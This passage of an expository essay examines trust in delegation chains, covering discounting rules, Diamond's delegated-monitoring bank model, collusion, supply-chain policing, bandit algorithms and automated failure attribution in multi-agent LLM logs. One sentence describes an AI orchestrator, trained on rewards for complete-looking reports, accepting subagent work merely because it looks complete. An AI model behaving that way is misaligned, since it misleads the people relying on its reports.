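The same sentence appears in Jøsang, Marsh and Pope's paper, where it defines only one of the three discounting rules. Under that rule, John's disbelief in Mary does turn into disbelief in Peter. In the running example, his opinion of Peter would be (0.72, 0.09, 0.19), with an expected value of 0.815. Jøsang and colleagues say the rule is suitable only when the situation makes such behaviour plausible. *An analysis of trust transitivity taking base rate into account* by Bhuiyan, Jøsang and Xu, which Falcone and Castelfranchi cite, also analyses three cases of transitivity.

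The objection doesn't apply to the conservative rule, under which John's disbelief in Mary means he thinks she doesn't know how good Peter is. That is a doubt about her knowledge, not her honesty, so the rule suits the doctor who is honest but naive about mechanics. The later paper on conflicting sources is broader still, because it defines a recommender's integrity as the probability that a recommendation reflects the truth. An honest mistake therefore counts against a recommender as much as a lie does.

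The rule that Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise can be right even when the recommender is sincere. If Mary is impressed by smooth talkers, and smooth talkers make worse registrars than average, her honest praise is evidence against Peter. Which rule to use depends on how her recommendations relate to the facts, whatever her motives.

But a single number for Mary's reliability doesn't separate her judgment from her honesty, and John needs to know about both. If she is a poor judge, she is probably a poor judge whoever asks, but if she is dishonest, she may still tell the truth until she has something to gain. All 18 recommendations in John's record, 16 of them good, may come from occasions when Mary had nothing to gain from her answer. If so, the record is good evidence of her skill but weak evidence of what she will say about somebody she has already hired. Falcone and Castelfranchi are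 right that he should ask about her qualities as well as her score.

Discounting also treats every fault in a recommender as a loss of information, although some faults are predictable. Suppose Mary tells everyone that her helpers are 95 per cent reliable, and on average they turn out to be 70 per cent reliable. John should replace her figure with 70 per cent rather than mix it with a base rate.

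In *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* (2012), Jøsang and his co-authors concede that all the mathematical rules for passing trust along are ad hoc, and that any simple one will predict human trust rather poorly. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013) responded to the lack of an agreed rule by listing properties that a good one should have and proposing a family of discounting rules that have them. Jøsang and his co-authors instead treat a recommendation as evidence for a hypothesis about the person recommended.

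In ordinary probability, the value of Mary's recommendation depends on how likely she would be to recommend Peter if he were good, and how likely if he were bad. Suppose half of all registrars are good. If Mary recommends 90 per cent of the good ones and 60 per cent of the bad ones, her recommendation raises the probability that Peter is good from 0.50 to 0.60. If she recommends only 60 per cent of the good ones but 10 per cent of the bad ones, the probability rises to 0.86. A recommendation from someone who is hard to please is stronger evidence, even though she overlooks many good people. John needs to know how Mary treats both good and bad registrars, but he doesn't need to decide whether her errors come from dishonesty or poor judgement.

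### Whether choosing Peter is a recommendation

Mary often gives Peter the job without saying anything about him. In the system of Jøsang, Gollmann and Au, this also counts as a recommendation, because whoever delegates a right must attach an opinion on how likely the recipient is to use it properly. An owner can require several endorsements. If the threshold is 0.9 and each endorsement is worth (0.6, 0, 0.4), two independent endorsements don't meet it, with an expected value of 0.88, but three do, with 0.91.

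Mary's choice of Peter comes with no such figure. She may have picked him because he was cheap, because he was free that week, or because she always asks him. John can estimate how much to infer from her choice by asking how likely she would have been to pick Peter if he were bad at the job.

Suppose again that half of all registrars are good, and that Mary can always tell which. If she chose Peter on merit from five candidates, the probability that he is good is 97 per cent, because she would hire a bad one only if all five were bad. With two candidates, it is 75 per cent. If Peter was the only one available, it is 50 per cent, and Mary's perfect judgement makes no difference. The same applies to an AI orchestrator that needs a pricing agent and has only one on its list.

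Even when Mary has many registrars to choose from, her choice can be uninformative if she chooses by price or out of habit. If she hires the cheapest of five, and price has nothing to do with quality, John's estimate is back at 50 per cent. If cheap registrars tend to be worse, her choice is a reason to think less of Peter. Mary may return to Peter every year because he has never let her down, or because she has never looked for anyone else. Her return to him after good years is stronger evidence in his favour if she hired somebody different after a bad year.

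Mary's choice of Peter also depends on the alternatives, whereas an opinion in subjective logic is about Peter himself. She may think he is mediocre and still be right to hire him if the other candidates were worse.

When John asks Mary whether Peter is any good after she has hired him, he is also asking whether she chose well, so she has an obvious reason to say yes. Suppose John's probability that Peter is good is 75 per cent after her choice. If she would praise 95 per cent of her good helpers and 85 per cent of her bad ones, her praise raises it only to 77 per cent. If she declines to praise him, it falls to 50 per cent. John also shouldn't treat her choice and her praise as separate recommendations, since both may rest on the same impression of Peter.

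Her own interest can also help John, because a bad registrar would waste her time and damage her reputation. Whether that is enough to make her choose carefully depends on how much she stands to lose.

John can rely less on Mary's judgement by asking her for facts. If she tells him that Peter has run 18 registration desks for her and that she never had to step in, he can form his own opinion from those counts. He still relies on her honesty and her memory, but he can decide for himself what counts as a good result. He can also ask whom else she considered. If she says nobody, he should give her choice very little weight.

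## What the delegate's own stake tells the principal

Mary has an incentive to praise Peter, the registrar she has already hired, so John may learn more from what she would lose if Peter failed. If she would lose enough, John can expect her to have chosen carefully, even if he has never heard of Peter and doesn't ask for her opinion.

Suppose vetting a registrar costs Mary 2, with her time and money counted in the same units. Registrars she hasn't vetted fail 20 per cent of the time, and those who pass her vetting fail 5 per cent of the time. If each failure costs her L, vetting saves her 0.15L on average. It pays only if

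0.15L > 2, or L > 13.3

L includes any penalty in Mary's contract and the value of the work she would lose later. If L is 20, John can expect a failure rate of 5 per cent. If L is 10, he should expect 20 per cent, unless Mary is conscientious enough to vet at her own expense.

Mary bears the loss only when somebody traces the failure to her. If John traces only half of the failures, each one costs her L/2 on average, so L must exceed 26.7 before she vets. Some failures are easy to miss, for example when people give up on a confusing registration form and stay at home. The threshold also depends on how much good the vetting does:

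| Change to the example | Mary vets only if L exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3 |
| John traces only half of the failures to her | 26.7 |
| Vetting cuts the failure rate only to 15 per cent | 40 |
| Unvetted registrars fail only 8 per cent of the time | 66.7 |

In the bottom row, Mary probably won't vet anyone, but John has little to fear because most registrars are good anyway.

A penalty affects Mary's choice only up to the amount she can pay. If her contract sets L at 50 but she has only 10, she will act as though L were 10. John could instead offer her a bonus for success, but it would also have to exceed 13.3. Since a vetted registrar succeeds 95 per cent of the time, he would pay about 12.7 on average to get vetting that costs 2. He can avoid the extra expense by making part of Mary's ordinary fee depend on success, if the fee is large enough.

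### Reliance without direct trust

Mary can also protect herself by repairing Peter's failures. Suppose L is 100 and she can repair any failure for 5. If she vets nobody, repairs cost her 0.2 × 5 = 1 on average. If she vets, she pays 2 for vetting and an average of 0.25 for repairs. She is better off not vetting, and her repairs ensure that registration always gets done, even though Peter still fails one time in five.

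Mary's large stake is therefore a good reason for John to rely on her arrangement, but it may not help him judge Peter. It does so only if John knows that vetting is Mary's easiest way to protect herself. Even then, the 5 per cent failure rate applies only to registrars working for Mary.

### Why depositors need not check a bank's borrowers

Bank depositors rely on strangers in much the same way. Their money goes to borrowers they never meet, and they can't see whether the bank monitors those borrowers. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, explained why depositors may not need to see this. Earlier researchers had taken the functions of banks as given, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022).

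*Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (Diamond, 1996) gives a simplified version of the model. A business needs $1 million for a project that will return $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2. Only the owner sees the outcome. The money has to come from 10,000 investors with $100 each, who want an expected return of 5 per cent. Monitoring the business would cost each investor $200, or $2 million in total, which is twice the loan.

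Without monitoring, the investors' best contract is a fixed debt, with the right to shut the business down if it pays less. In this model, a shutdown destroys everything. Since the business can pay the full debt only when the project does well, it must promise $1.3125 million to give the investors $1.05 million on average, which is an interest rate of 31.25 per cent.

A lender who monitored the business would know when it really had only $1 million, and could accept that sum instead of shutting it down. The investors would therefore like a banker to monitor for all of them, but they can't see whether the banker does. Diamond's solution is to put the banker in the same position as the business. The bank owes its depositors a fixed sum, and if it pays less, they close it and the banker gets nothing.

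This fails if the bank makes only one loan. The depositors need more than $1 million back, so the bank goes under whenever its borrower has a bad year, however well the banker monitors. With two independent loans, it works as follows:

1. Both borrowers have a bad year with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The bank can survive the other 96 per cent of the time.
2. The bank raises $2 million and promises depositors $2.1875 million, which gives them $2.1 million on average.
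3. If one borrower has a bad year, the bank collects $1 million from that borrower and the full debt, F, from the other. F must be at least $1.1875 million for the bank to pay its depositors.
4. Monitoring earns the banker money only in this case, which has probability 0.32. Since monitoring both loans costs $400, the banker does it only if 0.32 × (F + $1 million − $2.1875 million) exceeds $400. F must therefore exceed $1.18875 million.

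The bank can lend at about 18.9 per cent, so the borrowers are better off than with direct loans at 31.25 per cent. The last step is the same kind of calculation as Mary's decision about vetting. The banker also earns about $122,000 on average for $400 worth of monitoring, because a banker with no wealth to lose must stand to lose a profit instead. John's bonus to Mary was expensive for much the same reason.

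The depositors have good reason to rely on the bank, but not to lend directly to its borrowers on the same terms. If they lent to a borrower at 18.9 per cent without monitoring, they would be repaid only when the project did well, and would get back about 95 cents on average for every dollar lent.

As a bank makes more independent loans, its chance of failing approaches zero and the lending rate falls towards 6.3 per cent. Diamond cautions that this is too optimistic because borrowers tend to get into trouble together. If the two borrowers' bad years had a correlation of 0.5, they would coincide 12 per cent of the time instead of 4. The bank would then have to charge about 39 per cent, and the borrowers would do better without the bank.

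The model also suggests when a stake stops motivating oversight. A banker who expects the bank to fail anyway has nothing left to protect and will cut back on monitoring. An organiser who is about to go out of business may likewise stop vetting her helpers, even though her contract and past record look the same as before.

### What it costs to contract through one agent

John could sign separate contracts with Mary and Peter instead of having Mary contract with Peter. Economists have studied how much a principal loses by contracting with only one of them. In most of their models, the hidden information is the sub-delegate's cost rather than the quality of his work.

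Suppose registration is worth 100 to John, and Peter's cost of doing it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only Peter knows his cost. If John deals with Peter directly, John's best offer is 50. Peter accepts half the time, so John gains 25 on average.

Now suppose John deals only with Mary, who knows no more about Peter's cost than he does. His best offer to her is 50 if registration gets done. She then offers Peter 25 to leave room for her own profit, and Peter accepts only a quarter of the time. John's average gain falls to 12.5. Another intermediary between Mary and Peter would halve it again, to 6.25. Each party in the chain takes a margin, so less of the work gets done, a problem economists call double marginalisation.

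John can solve it by charging Mary 25 in advance and promising her 100 if registration gets done. Mary now gets the full value of the work, so she offers Peter 50, just as John would. John keeps the 25 whatever happens, which is what he would gain on average by dealing with Peter himself.

Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found general conditions under which contracting through one agent costs the principal nothing. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, lists them in his survey of the field:

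- The principal can observe what the delegate pays the sub-delegate, or how much of the work the delegate does personally.
- The principal contracts with the delegate before the delegate contracts or communicates with the sub-delegate.
- The delegate is indifferent to risk, and nothing limits how much the delegate can lose.

The order of contracting matters in this example. If Mary could ask Peter about his cost first, she would refuse to pay John 25 whenever that cost was too high for her to profit. She must also be able to bear a loss, because Peter turns down her offer half the time and she then loses the 25.

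John needs to observe payments or work when Mary can do some of the registration herself. She earns more by keeping a larger share of it, so she passes too little to Peter, even when he would be cheaper. John can correct this by subsidising what she passes on or taxing what she keeps, but only if he can see one or the other. If the task needs fixed amounts of work from each of them, she can't shift the work to herself, so John doesn't need this information.

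According to Mookherjee, the result extends to chains with many layers if the work divides along the same lines as the hierarchy. When the conditions fail, the losses can accumulate from layer to layer. He thinks the conditions fit a large, well-funded contractor better than a salaried manager, who usually can't afford to bear the risk.

In these models, if the agents can easily tell the principal everything they know, direct contracting is never worse than delegation, because the principal could copy any decision they would make. If Mary and Peter can't report every detail to John, delegation can be better, since Mary can use details he would never have heard. But even then John needs some information about the subcontract, so the result doesn't show that he can safely ignore how Mary deals with Peter.

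### Collusion between the delegate and the sub-delegate

The contracts that make delegation costless are vulnerable to collusion. Suppose John refunds a fifth of what Mary pays Peter, to encourage her to pass on work. Peter's real price is 60, but he and Mary agree on an invoice for 100. John refunds 20 instead of 12, Peter secretly returns the extra 40 to Mary, and they have 8 to share. Mary and Peter would also like to talk before she signs John's contract, and John may find it hard to stop them.

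Peter can also bribe Mary to ignore what she learns about him. Suppose a quarter of registrars are bad and fail 65 per cent of the time, while the others fail 5 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is then 20 per cent, as in the vetting example. If Mary loses 20 from each failure, vetting is worthwhile for her, and she expects to lose 12 more from a bad registrar than from a good one. But a bad registrar can still get the job by offering her more than 12, so John needs to know what the job is worth to Peter as well as what Mary would lose.

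John faces the same difficulty if he hires an expert to advise him. Without collusion, an expert who knows the suppliers' costs would have no reason to withhold them from John, but the suppliers can pay the expert to keep quiet. Mookherjee therefore sees collusion as one possible reason to put such experts in charge of the suppliers. The experts profit from their knowledge in either role, so John may lose nothing by delegating.

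Models of collusion differ on whether John should also deal with Peter directly. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, Mary and Peter may both shirk, and Mary can see how hard Peter works. In many cases, John loses nothing by paying only Mary and letting her pay Peter. In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, Mary and Peter instead hide their costs, and John always does better by offering each of them a contract. Peter can then turn down Mary's terms and accept John's, so she has to treat him better and pass on more of the work. Mookherjee acknowledges that the intuitive reasons for this difference are not very clear.

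### Suppliers asked to police their own suppliers

Some large manufacturers ask their direct suppliers to enforce environmental and labour standards on firms further down the supply chain. *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains* (Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues, 2015) calls this a "double agency role". The direct supplier has to meet the standards in its own factories and get its suppliers to meet them too.

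Wilhelm and colleagues conclude from three case studies in different institutional settings that the manufacturer should give a supplier separate incentives for meeting standards itself and for getting its own suppliers to meet them. A supplier that can lose a contract over conditions in its own factory may lose nothing over conditions at the firm that makes its screws. The manufacturer also needs better information about the second tier. Whether the supplier took on the second role depended on its resources, whether the standards were environmental or social, and how the manufacturer used its power. It also depended on whether the manufacturer's purchasing and sustainability departments had compatible goals, since a buyer who demands the lowest price can easily undermine a colleague who demands better working conditions.

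Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues (2016) compared seven supply chains and labelled one type of chain "don't bother". They identified three main factors that determine when and how manufacturers reach their suppliers' suppliers: the complexity of the chain, the direct supplier's ability to manage sustainability, and the difference between environmental and social standards.

Case studies can show how the double role works, but not how often it works. In *Cascading Sustainability in Multi-tier Supply Chains*, Wilhelm and Villena (2021) studied 134 Chinese suppliers of one European electronics company, which they call Tronics, to find out which suppliers adopted sustainable procurement, for example by auditing their own suppliers or choosing them by environmental and labour criteria. They combined audit and purchasing records from 2015 to 2018 with a survey and public data.

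Suppliers were more likely to do this if they had an integrated system for managing quality, the environment, and health and safety, or if they worked with industry associations and campaign groups. Both effects were stronger when Tronics bought a small or moderate share of the supplier's output. When Tronics bought a large share, it could persuade suppliers that had themselves broken its standards to do it, but it had little influence over those with critical violations, such as a lack of controls on workers' exposure to chemicals.

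Tronics' share of a supplier's sales is a rough measure of what the supplier could lose. The results suggest that a larger stake can make up for some lack of willingness, but a supplier also needs to be able to manage other firms. A supplier's own violations did not reliably predict whether it would neglect its suppliers, contrary to what earlier case studies suggested. A firm's conduct in its own factory may therefore be a poor guide to how well it supervises others.

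The direct suppliers in this study probably had little to lose by neglecting the second role. Wilhelm and Villena say global brands usually keep buying from a supplier that fails to pass on their standards. In the vetting example, this would make L close to zero. The study measured whether suppliers adopted certain practices, which doesn't show that conditions improved at the firms below them.

Tracing failures is difficult too, because many companies don't know who is in their supply chain. *On the riskiness of lower‐tier suppliers* cites a 2015 survey of 525 companies in 71 countries, in which 73.5 per cent of respondents said they didn't know their second- and third-tier suppliers. Direct suppliers often keep the names confidential. A manufacturer can require its direct suppliers to buy from an approved list, but it then has to do some of the vetting itself.

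### A simulation of rewards along a chain

*Managing Obligation Delegation* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) simulates 100 agents that receive tasks with deadlines and can pass them to one another. An agent that passes on a task pays the recipient a share of the task's reward equal to the recipient's trust rating, which depends on how often the recipient has completed tasks. If the reward were 100 credits and the recipient's rating were 0.6, the recipient would receive 60 credits and the delegating agent would keep 40. If nobody completes the task, neither earns anything.

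The reward shrinks along a chain. In one example, three successive agents have ratings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and a task starts with 100 credits. The first agent receives 30, the second receives 15 of that 30, and the third does the work for 12. This discourages agents from passing tasks on, but it also leaves the smallest reward for the agent that does the work.

Chen and colleagues also tested different ways of assigning blame. In one version, the agent that accepted a task takes all the blame for a failure. In another, everyone in the chain shares it, and those nearer the end take more. In a chain of four, the shares are 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent.

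Without incentives, the agents completed about 35 per cent of all tasks. With incentives, they completed 68 per cent when they could pass on a task only once, and 67 per cent when they could pass it on repeatedly. But every 50 time steps, the program raised the agents' likelihood of completing tasks by an amount that depended on their earnings. The improvement was therefore partly built into the simulation, and is weak evidence that incentives would work on people or real AI agents.

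Sharing the blame made little difference to the results. This is weak evidence about whether a stake makes delegates more careful, because each agent chose delegates by a fixed rule. The choice of rule had a modest effect. When agents could pass on a task only once and shared the blame, those that chose the most trusted candidate saw about 46 per cent of their delegated tasks completed, compared with about 41 per cent for those that chose the least trusted one to keep more of the reward.

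### Who has a stake when the delegate is an AI agent

An AI orchestrator normally owns nothing, so it has no money to lose when a subagent fails. John also can't assume that it fears for its reputation. Tomašev and colleagues argue that most current agents probably have no hidden agenda but can still pursue a badly specified objective. For example, an orchestrator whose training rewarded reports that look complete might accept a subagent's work because it looks complete.

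The stake belongs to the developer that built the orchestrator or the business that deployed it. Either can lose customers or face claims for damages, and laws such as California's AB 316 affect how much they stand to lose. Over many tasks, careful testing can be worthwhile even if each failure costs them little. Suppose a developer spends 2,000 testing the subagents it might use, and this cuts their failure rate from 20 to 5 per cent. Over 10,000 tasks, testing prevents 1,500 failures, so it pays if each failure costs the developer more than about 1.33.

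This reasoning works best for predefined subagents. If the orchestrator creates or finds a subagent during a task, the orchestrator has to do any vetting itself. The developer's stake gives the developer a reason to build an orchestrator that vets well, but John can rely on this only if he also believes that the developer succeeded.

Long chains make this harder. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass between agents unquestioned. A human subcontractor who must pay for a mistake has a reason to stop and ask. Tomašev and colleagues want developers to build agents that do the same when a request is ambiguous, even if it appears safe.

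The developer's stake can also be smaller than it looks. If thousands of customers use the same model, one defect can harm many of them at once, and the claims may exceed what the developer can pay. Contracts can reduce the stake further. Suppose Northstar's coordinating agent buys a price calculation for 50 cents from an outside agent whose developer limits its liability to that fee. If the outside agent misprices a $40,000 proposal, its developer owes Northstar at most 50 cents. Unless the developer has a reputation to protect and Northstar can trace the error to the outside agent, the sales manager has little reason to assume that anyone tested that agent carefully.

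## Learning from outcomes along a delegation chain

A penalty for failure affects Mary only if John can trace failures to her, and he must also trace failures to learn from them. When a task passes through several agents and fails, he must decide how much to lower his trust in each. Most methods for calculating trust from experience assume that the agent who accepts a task also carries it out, so they attribute the whole outcome to that agent.

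*Sub-delegation and Trust* (Burnett and Oren, 2012) illustrates the problem with a hotel booking. Alice asks Bob to book her a hotel. Bob knows little about hotels, so he asks Charlie, who passes the request to Debbie. Debbie books a bad hotel. Burnett and Oren's intuition is that Bob has done nothing wrong, and that Alice should lose a little trust in him, more in Charlie and most in Debbie.

### Dividing one failure between three agents

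Burnett and Oren compare six rules for weighting an outcome by an agent's position in the chain. The greater the weight, the more the outcome changes the agent's trust rating.

| Rule | Who receives the weight |
|---|---|
| AllFirst | The first agent receives all of it. |
| AllLast | The last agent receives all of it. |
| Uniform | All agents receive equal shares. |
| Increasing | Shares grow towards the end of the chain. |
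| Decreasing | Shares shrink towards the end of the chain. |
| AllFull | Every agent receives full weight, as if it had done the task alone. |

To see the difference, suppose Alice has seen three good outcomes and no bad ones from each of Bob, Charlie and Debbie. Burnett and Oren use Jøsang's subjective logic, in which that record gives each of them a rating of (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.80 with a base rate of 0.5. A failure with weight w counts as w bad outcomes, so the new rating is 4 / (5 + w). If the increasing shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the decreasing shares are the reverse (invented figures), one bad hotel changes the ratings as follows:

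| Rule | Bob | Charlie | Debbie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Increasing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Decreasing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| AllFull | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The Increasing rule matches the intuition about the hotel. Burnett and Oren then tested all six rules in a simulation of agents with different levels of competence at different kinds of task. An agent that received a task could decline it, do it or pass it on, depending on its own ability and its trust in the agents it could contact. Decreasing and AllFull appeared to produce the most benefit for the system as a whole.

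### Why the intuitive rule did worse

Burnett and Oren don't explain why their intuition and their result disagree. A likely reason is that judging Bob fairly is different from predicting what will happen if Alice asks him again. The prediction doesn't depend on whether Bob was at fault. If he is likely to pass her next request to Charlie, she should expect another bad hotel.

Suppose Bob books half of Alice's hotels himself and gets 95 per cent of them right. He passes the other half to Charlie and Debbie, and only 60 per cent of those turn out well. When Alice asks Bob, she therefore gets a good hotel 77.5 per cent of the time. An outcome has a weight of 1 when Bob works alone. When he delegates, his weight is 1 under AllFull, 1/2 under Decreasing and 1/6 under Increasing. After many bookings, his rating settles at these values:

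| Rule | Bob's long-run rating |
|---|---|
| AllFull | 0.78 |
| Decreasing | 0.83 |
| Increasing | 0.90 |

The AllFull rating is an accurate forecast. The Increasing rating is closer to the quality of Bob's own bookings, but Alice would be disappointed if she used it to choose whom to ask.

This explanation is incomplete, because AllFirst would also give Bob an accurate rating of 0.78 but wasn't among the best rules. Perhaps it did worse because Alice learns nothing about Charlie and Debbie, whom she may later want to ask directly. The two-page paper doesn't contain enough detail to check this.

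The weights matter here only because Bob sometimes works alone. If he delegated every booking to the same two people, any rule that gave all three a fixed share would eventually rate them all at 0.60, because it would give successes and failures the same weight. The shares would affect only how quickly the ratings reached that value. No choice of weights can therefore show whether the bad hotels are due to Debbie's poor taste or Charlie's poor instructions, for the same reason that a meeting's success can't show whether it was due to Peter's reliability or Mary's repairs.

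### Collecting trust by passing a task around

Burnett and Oren warn that agents can exploit AllFull. Members of a group can pass a task among themselves before delegating it to an excellent agent, and each member then receives full credit for the success.

Suppose Alice knows nothing about Bob, his four friends or Debbie, so all six start with a rating of 0.50. Bob and his friends pass each of ten bookings around before sending it to Debbie, who finds a good hotel each time. Under AllFull, all six ratings rise to 0.92, although Bob and his friends have done nothing useful.

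Burnett and Oren say that the Decreasing rule prevents this, because each extra agent reduces everyone's share. The extra agents do make the scheme less attractive to Bob. If he gave the bookings directly to Debbie, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, his rating would rise to 0.88. If he sent them through his four friends first, with shares in the ratio 6:5:4:3:2:1, his rating would rise only to 0.79.

But in both cases Bob gets more credit than Debbie, who did all the work. Her rating reaches 0.81 in the short chain and 0.60 in the long one. This does no harm as long as Alice only wants to know whether to send requests to Bob. If Bob and Debbie later both offer to make a booking personally, Alice will wrongly choose Bob.

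### Learning about a delegate who has a choice of helpers

John can also draw the wrong conclusion from his own experience if he doesn't know that Mary passes work on. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) gives an example, retold here with different names. John can hire Mary or another organiser, Carol. Mary gives registration to either Peter or Paula, while Carol always gives it to Frank. Paula is the best registrar and Peter the worst. John tries Mary, who happens to use Peter, and registration fails. He then tries Carol, and Frank succeeds.

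John now prefers Carol. If he knew about the helpers, he would realise that nobody has tried Paula yet and that Mary deserves another chance.

Oren treats John's choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler who doesn't know the machines' odds has to divide his plays between the machine with the best record and others that may turn out to be better. Ordinary bandit algorithms would treat Mary as a single machine. Oren's versions consider everyone who might end up doing the work, and calculate an agent's value recursively:

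1. If an agent can't pass the task to anyone new, its value is its own success rate.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm first calculates the value of each agent it could pass the task to, in the same way.
3. It then combines these values according to how the agent chooses between them.

An agent that can either do the task or delegate it counts as one of its own helpers. The algorithm also ignores anyone already in the chain, so a task can't return to an agent that already delegated it.

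In the simplest algorithm, called ε-greedy, an agent usually chooses the candidate with the highest value, but picks one at random with probability ε. The value of a delegating agent is then

value = (1 − ε) × best helper's value + ε × average of all the helpers' values

Suppose the success rates are 0.4 for Peter, 0.9 for Paula and 0.7 for Frank, and ε is 0.1. Mary's value is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.65, or about 0.88, and Carol's is 0.7. If Mary had used Peter for nine of her first ten meetings, her plain success rate would be about 0.45, and John would have hired Carol.

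The figure of 0.88 depends on Mary usually choosing Paula from now on. If she picks Peter out of habit, John should expect 0.4, however good Paula is. To judge a delegate by her possible helpers, he needs to know how she chooses among them as well as who they are.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling did best of the algorithms in Oren's tests. It represents each registrar's record as a beta distribution. For each decision, it draws a random number from every registrar's distribution. An organiser's value is the highest number drawn for any of her helpers, and John hires the organiser with the highest value.

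The numbers for a registrar with a long record stay close to that registrar's success rate, but they vary widely when the record is short, so a newcomer sometimes gets the highest number and therefore a trial. Suppose Frank has succeeded 7 times out of 10 and Paula is untried. If every registrar's distribution starts flat between 0 and 1, Paula's number will be higher than Frank's a third of the time. John will therefore hire Mary at least that often, and Mary will have a chance to try Paula.

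Oren compared ordinary and delegation-aware versions of four algorithms. Two of them, UCB and Beta-UCB, add a bonus to an agent's success rate when there is little evidence about it. He measured regret, the success lost by not always making the best choice. The main test used 20 agents and 100 random networks, in which any two agents had a 0.3 chance of being linked. He also tried 10 and 50 agents.

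| Algorithm | Effect of taking onward delegation into account |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | It helped with 10, 20 and 50 agents. |
| Beta-UCB | With 20 agents, it hurt at first and helped later. With 50, it still hurt after 20,000 rounds, though the gap was closing. |
| ε-greedy | With 20 agents, it helped very slightly. |
| UCB | With 20 agents, it hurt, even with a smaller bonus for uncertainty. |

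Awareness can hurt performance because it gives the algorithm more possibilities to explore. When Oren raised the chance of a link to 0.6, both UCB algorithms performed poorly with the extra exploration, while Thompson sampling still did well. In another kind of network, where agents had few choices, awareness made almost no difference.

This exploration pays off only over many tasks, so John, with one meeting a year, would do better to ask other people about Paula.

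### When everyone is learning at once

Bandit algorithms usually assume that each option's odds of success stay the same. *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation* (Afanador, Baptista and Oren) points out that this assumption fails when the delegates are learning too. Suppose John delegates to Mary, who delegates to Peter or Paula. While Mary tries the two equally often, John sees a success rate of 65 per cent. Once she settles on Paula, the rate rises to 90 per cent, so John's early record underestimates Mary.

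Afanador and colleagues instead model delegation as a game. An agent that receives a task can carry it out, which ends the game, or pass it to a neighbour. Each agent chooses by comparing the rewards it expects from each option, taking into account what the next agent may do. After an agent carries out the task, every agent in the chain learns whether the task succeeded.

They simulated 156 agents in five kinds of network, with 1,000 trials in each. Their algorithm clearly outperformed the bandit algorithms in tree-shaped networks. In networks that formed at random as agents delegated, it tied for best with a bandit method based on the Gittins index, which weighs an option's expected reward against the benefit of learning more about it.

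Thompson sampling did relatively poorly in some of these networks, where Afanador and colleagues used a version in which each agent judged only its immediate neighbours. In Oren's successful version from 2023, an agent also considers whom its neighbours might ask, so the two results may not conflict.

### When the delegate controls the record

All three studies depend on agents knowing who took part. Alice can't lower Debbie's rating if she has never heard of her, and John can't calculate Mary's value from her helpers' records if Mary doesn't share them. Oren says that agents in his model can see the whole system, and he leaves partial information to future work, as Burnett and Oren did in 2012.

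Oren also mentions that a delegate may have reasons to reveal the chain selectively. The delegate may want to take credit for a success without saying who did the work, but name the person who let her down when a task fails.

Suppose Peter runs ten registration desks for Mary and eight go well. Mary tells John about Peter's role only for the two that failed. John then records eight successes and no failures for Mary, and two failures and no successes for Peter. With a base rate of 0.5, he rates Mary at 0.90 and Peter at 0.25. With the full record, he would rate Peter at 0.75.

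Nothing Mary told John was false. To avoid the error, he needs her to name her helpers either every time or before he knows the outcome. A record she can't edit would also work.

### Finding the mistake in a log

AI systems can log such a record automatically, so the principal no longer has to divide the blame by position in the chain. But somebody still has to read the log, and a failed run may contain a hundred steps by several agents. A mistake in one step may become visible only much later.

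Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed using language models to identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which the decisive error occurred, a task they call automated failure attribution. They define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest counts as the cause.

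The Who&When dataset contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of agents. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and the logs from those have at most ten steps. The other logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with specialised agents for jobs such as browsing the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for GPT-4o to find an error in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the error. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent that made the error, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2 per cent of the time. On the short logs, reading the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would have.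 On the longest logs, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the step.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several recent models directly which agent was responsible for a failure. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 66.7 per cent of the short logs and 82.1 per cent of the long ones. But the percentages for the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 long logs. If Opus 5 was right on 23 of 28, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 64 and 92 per cent.

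*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) improved accuracy by having the model map how information moved through the run. The model first identifies which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then picks out suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and how later steps handled it. Finally, it compares the suspicious steps and judges whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

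In one Who&When log, the agents had to count the films that appeared on two lists. At step 12, the web agent retrieved a table that included *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, an assistant agent overlooked that film when it compared the lists, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human experts had. An investigator who looked only at the final answer might have blamed the step that printed it or the agent that searched the web.

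The main results are:

| Method and model | Logs | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 2025 method for each measure, GPT-4o | Who&When, average over short and long logs | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, short logs | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| Direct question, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, long logs | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| DeFA, GLM-5.2 | Who&When, all 184 logs | 72.3 | 52.7 |
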